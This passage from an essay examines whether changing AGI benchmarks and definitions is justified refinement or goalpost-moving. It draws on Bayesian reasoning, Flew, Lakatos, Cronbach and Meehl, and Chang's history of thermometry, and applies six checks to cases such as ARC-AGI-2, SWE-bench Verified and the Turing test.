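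Marcus says that his own goalposts have not moved, and the wording of his definition has stayed the same. But "resourcefulness" and "reliability" have no numerical thresholds, so he could apply them more strictly without changing the wording. The cooking test is also more demanding than the Levels of AGI scheme, which covers only non-physical tasks. The bar can look too low to Marcus and too high to Béchard partly because they never used the same standard. *Summits and Goalposts*, by gus1365199, quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that current systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

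### Were the tests only proxies?

A success can also show that the task required less than people had supposed. Writing out the usual argument shows how this is possible:

1. Whoever can do this task is generally intelligent.
2. This system can do the task.
3. Therefore, this system is generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows, but the first premise is an empirical generalisation from people. Human abilities tend to go together, so a test of one can indirectly measure the others, but machines may not show the same pattern. If a system does the task and there is independent evidence that it is not generally intelligent, the premise is false. Deep Blue disproved Hofstadter's premise about chess in this way, since it could play chess but do nothing else.

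Without that evidence, a critic who says "it passed, but it isn't intelligent, so the test was bad" is assuming the point in dispute. Nobody needed to assume that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent, but the case is much harder for a language model that can converse, write code and solve mathematical problems.

Probabilities make the disagreement more precise. Let $G$ mean that a system is generally intelligent and $T$ that it passes a test. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of $G$ after a pass:

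$$P(G \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(T \mid G)\,P(G) + P(T \mid \neg G)\,P(\neg G)}$$

Suppose someone thinks a system has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If systems without general intelligence would pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises the probability from 10% to 91%. If they would pass half the time, the probability rises only to 17%. Hofstadter's 1979 forecast implied a pass rate near zero for systems without general intelligence, and he had good reason to raise that rate after seeing how Deep Blue worked.

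The blogger gus1365199 calls such successes "false summits", because an ability that once seemed sufficient for understanding or creativity turns out not to be enough. For example, a student in his graduate seminar had close online friends whom the student had never met in person. Comparing them with AI companions made the student realise that these friendships rested on an assumption that the two friends would meet if one of them travelled nearby. People had already relied on this criterion without noticing, because every earlier online friend had a body, so it was not invented to exclude machines.

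The obvious objection to this reply is that someone can give it after every success, claiming that the task needed less intelligence than everyone thought. No result could then ever count in favour of machine intelligence. Monin points to a double standard, saying that people dismiss AI as mimicry and pattern matching although humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts.

The objection doesn't refute the proxy argument, but it limits how often a sceptic can use it without raising their estimate. In the example, a pass raised the probability of general intelligence from 10% to 17%, even on the sceptical assumption that half of all systems without it would pass. If the system then passes four more independent tests of the same kind, the probability reaches about 68%. A sceptic who still says 10% after five passes is not weighing the evidence. The sceptic can reply that the tests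 aren't independent, because training on a huge amount of human writing might provide a shortcut to passing all of them. That may be correct, but it is a specific claim that others can investigate, for example by giving the system problems unlike anything in its training data.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 have restarted the argument. A few months earlier, when the best models still scored below 1%, gus1365199 had asked whether a future ARC-AGI-4 would move the goalposts. He thought not, because the makers of each edition describe in advance the new ability it tests, whereas a critic who moves the goalposts simply denies that each success counts. Someone who shares Béchard's view would see ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI, and its interest in a further test, as raising the standard again. Someone who shares Marcus's concern can point out that Astra's near-perfect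 score depended on OpenAI's own memory features.

ARC Prize's position is a version of the proxy argument, because a system might master small games with fixed rules without being able to acquire every skill that people can. ARC Prize had already said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI, so it didn't invent this reservation to exclude Astra. But its general criterion for AGI is open to the objection above, because no score on an existing test could satisfy that criterion.

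## How can justified refinement be told from goalpost-moving?

Some people think the bar for AGI has risen, and others think it has fallen. Both can point to changed standards, but a change alone doesn't show who is right. Philosophers have faced the same problem in arguments about nationality, geometry and heat. Their work suggests six checks, none of which is reliable by itself.

### Saving a claim by redefining its terms

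The philosopher Antony Flew described the best-known form of goalpost-moving in a story that Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* quotes. A Scotsman reads about a sex criminal in the English town of Sidcup and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about something worse done by a Mr Angus MacSporran of Aberdeen, and declares that no *true* Scotsman would do it. His original claim was about how Scots behave, and it was false. The new claim is safe from counterexamples, but only because it is about how he uses the word "Scotsman". Someone who responds to each machine success by saying that "real" intelligence is something else may be doing the same.

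Narrowing a term is sometimes justified. If someone says that all fish breathe through gills and is told that whales have lungs, they can fairly reply that whales aren't fish, because biologists have other reasons for separating the two, such as ancestry and milk. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, argues that context can make the move legitimate, including whether the speakers are discussing a definition or classification. Many arguments about AGI are of that kind.

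Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations*, explores the difference through an imaginary mathematics class. The pupils are discussing the claim that every polyhedron (a solid with flat faces, such as a cube) satisfies

$$V - E + F = 2$$

where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One pupil then imagines a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that this is a "monster" and not a polyhedron at all, because a polyhedron is a single surface. When his classmates produce two pyramids joined along an edge, which give 3, he adds a condition to exclude them. He does the same for a star-shaped solid (−6) and a picture frame (0). An exasperated classmate asks why he doesn't just define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the equation. The claim would then be true forever and tell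 nobody anything about solids.

The teacher calls this method monster-barring and rejects it because each redefinition is ad hoc, meaning that Delta introduces it only to exclude a particular counterexample. Lakatos shows in his footnotes that nineteenth-century mathematicians did propose such definitions. But as *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out, the solids that satisfy the equation turned out to deserve their own category. They are the ones whose surface can stretch into a sphere without tearing. Mathematicians needed the counterexamples to discover this, so a redefinition that comes after a counterexample can still be good.

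Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, later proposed that a revision of a theory is progress if it keeps the old theory's successes and predicts something new that turns out to be true. If the revision only reinterprets words to remove a contradiction, the theory has lost content. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, gives the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return. The comet appeared as predicted after Halley's death, and nobody had designed the theory to fit that observation.

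### How thermometers corrected the idea of temperature

A measurement can become more trustworthy than the judgement people first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use temperature as an example. People originally judged heat by touch, and they took an interest in mercury's expansion because it roughly matched what they felt. But observers using mercury agreed well, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later developed a theory that explained the connection between heat and expansion. Today, if a room feels warm but the thermometer reads 12°C, most people trust the thermometer.

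The same reversal happened in intelligence testing. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained about how stupid he was, psychologists would look for something else that affected his schoolwork or his teachers' opinions rather than conclude that the test had failed.

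The difficult part is choosing between instruments when nobody has a correct one. The philosopher Hasok Chang studied this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU lecture notes of the same title reproduce his comparison of thermometers filled with different liquids. All of them read 0 and 100 at the two fixed points, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. A physicist could not have found out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

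In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by comparing thermometers of the same type. If two of them disagree, at least one must be wrong, whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air. Chang calls this gradual process epistemic iteration. In The HPS Podcast's summary, researchers start from an imperfect position and use what they find to correct it.

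AI researchers can find some faults in the same way, such as the conflicting labels in PolicyGuardBench. But no theory yet connects benchmark scores to intelligence as firmly as physics connects the expansion of a gas to heat. So when a measurement conflicts with ordinary judgement, there is much less reason to trust a benchmark than a thermometer.

### Six checks

*Was the fault or the new standard on record before the system passed?* An objection that predates a result can't be a reaction to it. Delta's definitions are suspicious partly because he offers each one just after a counterexample. But researchers discover some faults only by studying a success, as mathematicians did with the polyhedra. Critics who object to everything also pass this check, because they always have an earlier objection to cite.

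*Can critics show the test's fault without citing who passed it?* If their only evidence against a test is that a machine passed it, they are assuming that the machine isn't intelligent. Morris and colleagues come close to this when they argue that the Turing test is clearly insufficient for AGI because language models pass some versions of it. But they also give the independent reason that the test often shows how easy it is to fool people.

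Cronbach and Meehl describe several ways to find faults in a test directly. Watching students take a mathematics test might show that they often misread the questions, in which case a low score doesn't necessarily mean weak mathematics. Correlations can also reveal faults. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, but scores on a creativity test have a correlation of 0.40 with scores on a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least $0.40^2$, or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity as they define it.

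The check can mislead because the system that passed is sometimes good evidence. For example, ARC Prize's move-replaying program got a perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which shows that a system can master them without any reasoning.

*Do the people we call intelligent meet the new standard?* A standard that most adults would fail can't be a minimum requirement for general intelligence, so one system shouldn't have to write prizewinning fiction and do doctoral-level mathematics to qualify. However, people may pass a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Almost anyone can tell sweet coffee from bitter by tasting it, but a machine without a sense of taste isn't less intelligent for failing. This check also doesn't apply to standards that measure something else, such as a safety threshold for cyberattacks that hardly any person could carry out.

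*Do the testers apply the change to all earlier systems, including those that gain?* A tester who looks for errors only in a rival's results may be right about every error and still produce a biased ranking. Styles and Miller did better when they reported GPT-4's gain on the corrected WorkBench, although that gain made later progress look smaller. Lakatos thought scientists could honestly stick with a failing theory only if they kept its record of failures public. For a benchmark, that means publishing the old and new scores side by side.

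A rule can apply to every model and still target one. If two models score 70 and 80, raising the pass mark from 75 to 85 changes the status of only the second. A missing score isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since testers can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn.

A justified refinement should predict something that the old standard did not, as Lakatos required of new theories. A better test of reasoning, for example, should help users predict more accurately how a model will perform on other reasoning tasks. Gevers and Daelemans looked for such an improvement in four revised common-sense tests and didn't reliably find one.

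In Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching, a test measures something worthwhile if coaching that raises a pupil's score also improves the pupil's intellectual work at school. If only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. For models that may have trained on ARC-like puzzles, researchers could check whether this training also helps with unfamiliar problems of other kinds.

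A lack of new predictions isn't always a reason to reject a change. Lakatos warned that a research programme may take decades to produce results, and a new test may also need time. Some corrections need no predictions at all, such as fixing the RuleArena Tax answer key, which was wrong.

*Does the new standard include a clear criterion for success?* Without one, a sceptic can always ask for more. Fallacy Files gives an example from the main book of Alcoholics Anonymous, according to which no "real alcoholic" ever regains control over drinking. By that definition, nobody can be sure that a living person is an alcoholic, because he might still learn to drink moderately. "Real intelligence" has the same problem if any future failure can disqualify a model. But a clear criterion can still be a bad one, as the $100 billion profit target shows.

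### Can a standard that renews itself be met?

ARC Prize's December 2024 criterion for AGI is met when it becomes impossible to find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Until then, whenever a system masters the existing tasks, the search for new ones starts again. ARC Prize can therefore justify a new benchmark without redefining AGI, but a critic may suspect that the search will never end.

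As a definition, the rule sets a fixed goal because it refers to the tasks that ordinary people find easy, and ARC Prize doesn't enlarge that set by finding another such task. The rule was also clearly unmet when ARC Prize published it. At its most expensive setting, o3-preview still failed about 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which ARC Prize considered straightforward for people.

Like the claim that all swans are white, it can be refuted by one failure but not proved by any number of successes. Whether finding new tasks is "impossible" also depends on who is looking and how long they keep trying.

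Statistics offers a way out. Let $q$ be the share of easy human tasks that still defeat a system. If testers pick $n$ such tasks at random and the system passes them all, they can find the largest value of $q$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 successes in a row, the testers could be 95% confident that the system fails fewer than about 1% of such tasks. They could announce beforehand that a 1% failure rate is good enough. Sampling the tasks would be hard, because nobody has a list of everything people find easy. ARC Prize instead looks for kinds of tasks that expose weaknesses, so a failure it finds proves that a weakness exists, but not that it is common.

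The rule is also one-sided, because it only looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A rule that looked for the reverse would show that people don't have general intelligence either, since few can translate between fifty languages. ARC Prize can reply that it defines AGI by comparison with human abilities, so people are the right reference. That is a fair answer, but it means the rule tests whether AI covers the range of human abilities, not whether AI is intelligent in some other way.

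Morris and colleagues have a similar rule for their "living benchmark". Taken literally, it would deny a system a level if there were even one ordinary human task it couldn't do. They answer that the remaining failures will eventually be too unusual to matter. They point out that individual people don't perform consistently across all tasks either, and are still generally intelligent.

This answer makes the goal reachable, and it is right about people. But it is hard to decide which failures are unusual. A company that wants to claim AGI could dismiss every failure as unusual, just as Delta dismissed the picture frame as a monster. To prevent this, testers would have to define "unusual" before they see the results, for example by how often people need to do the task in everyday life or at work.

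A self-renewing standard can be a legitimate goal, but nobody can meet it until its owners add a stopping rule. The owners also have to keep to their own definition. ARC Prize, for example, is considering a test of self-improvement, which might not fit its definition because ordinary people don't find it easy to improve an AI system. A test that most people would fail could still be useful, but a low score on it would not be evidence under ARC Prize's December 2024 rule.

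### Criteria that nobody can revise

Forecasters and gamblers avoid moving goalposts by agreeing on the criteria in advance. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Our World in Data (2023) reproduces the wording, which requires a single unified system that can do several things a typical college-educated person could easily do. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four conditions:

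- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges have to mistake the human for the AI;
- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous sentences on which people also score at least 90%;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission exam, using only images of the pages;
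- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The wording prevents both sceptics from raising the bar, such as by asking for the 99th percentile after a good SAT result, and enthusiasts from lowering it. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post by Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, which credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. That would leave only the Atari game. But the question asks for one system that meets all four conditions, and these are three different models. The claim about GPT-3 is also doubtful, since OpenAI's own results from 2020 put it just below 90% on the original Winograd questions and below 80% on the harder WinoGrande set.

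Fixed criteria also go out of date. The full SAT condition requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Current models were probably trained on more than that, and developers rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to check. The Loebner contest hasn't taken place since 2019, so forecasters would have to decide which other test is equivalent.

The Turing test condition may be the hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) explains that it is the only adversarial condition, because judges actively try to expose the machine. A judge could request something that AI companies train their models to refuse, and the refusal would reveal the machine without showing any lack of ability. In July 2026, Metaculus still listed August 2028 as the expected date for a weakly general AI. Some of that delay probably reflects the wording of the question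 more than the limits of the models.

The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a more detailed agreement in 2002. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the $20,000 stake going to a charity of the winner's choice. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings must place it at least level with two of the three people. GPT-4.5's wins in five-minute conversations therefore don't settle the bet. If a machine passes under these rules, Kapor loses even if he argues that the test never measured intelligence. But people who now see the test only as a measure of humanlikeness will learn less from the outcome than they would have expected in 2002.

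In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½. The program had won a game, but the bet was about a match, so the researchers had no grounds to claim victory. In 1989, Levy lost 4–0 to the computer Deep Thought. The result of the bet remains correct, but it only describes what chess programs could do by 1978.

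When a question no longer captures what forecasters care about, they can write a new one and leave the old one open. This preserves both records, just as publishing scores on two versions of a benchmark does.

### Five verdicts

The table applies the checks to five changes. The last one is OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

| Check | ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 | Withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified | Demotion of the Turing test | "Virtuoso" becomes "Exceptional" | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold |
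|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On record before the pass? | Yes | Partly | Yes | No general system had reached the level | Yes |
| Fault independent of who passed? | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No fault in the criterion | Yes |
| Do people meet it? | Partly | No new standard | No agreed replacement | Criterion unchanged | Not relevant |
| Applied to earlier systems? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No published re-ratings |
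| New predictions? | Not shown | No | Some | None needed | Not shown |
| Success defined? | For the contest, not for AGI | No | No | Criterion unchanged | Partly |
| Verdict | Refinement | Justified, but left a gap | Mixed | New label only | Refinement |

The timing of ARC-AGI-2 counts in its favor, because its makers had started work on it years before the o3-preview result. ARC Prize also set a definite goal by promising to keep its main contest open until an efficient open-source program scored 85%. The case for the change is weaker on human performance, because the average person scored well below 100%. Those human scores and the makers' focus on current models' weaknesses are reasons not to treat a 3% score as a measure of general reasoning ability, but they don't make the new test illegitimate.

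OpenAI had good grounds for dropping SWE-bench Verified, because tests that reject working code are faulty regardless of which models pass them. It had known of similar faults in the original SWE-bench since 2024, but it reported the ones in Verified only after scores had reached about 80%. It didn't rescore any models, so nobody can tell which of them would have gained. The faults justify dropping Verified but not recommending SWE-bench Pro as its replacement, and OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation.

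The new name for Level 4 hardly needs the checks. Morris and colleagues simply thought that "Exceptional" described the level better.

More than a year before it designated GPT-6 Astra Critical, OpenAI replaced a cybersecurity threshold that nobody could realistically test. The new threshold was easier to reach. Its main weakness is the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems", because OpenAI decides how many are enough.

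The Turing test is the closest case. Searle and Block raised their objections long before any language model passed, and the judges' small talk in the 2025 experiment is independent evidence of a fault in the test. If the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, instructions to act like a particular kind of person should also matter a great deal, as they did for GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen did not publish this prediction beforehand, so it is weaker support than the return of Halley's comet was for Newton's theory.

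However, critics of the test have not agreed on what a machine should do instead. Some also treat machines' success on the test as sufficient evidence against it.

Whether someone is refining a standard or moving the goalposts depends on what they claim now and what they said before. It is reasonable to say that passing the Turing test doesn't prove general intelligence, but not that it shows nothing, because a system has to use language well and follow a conversation to pass. Searle can reject GPT-4.5's result without moving the goalposts, since he rejected the test in 1980. Someone who offered the test as proof of machine intelligence in 2020, and dropped it in 2025 only because a machine had passed, has moved the goalposts.
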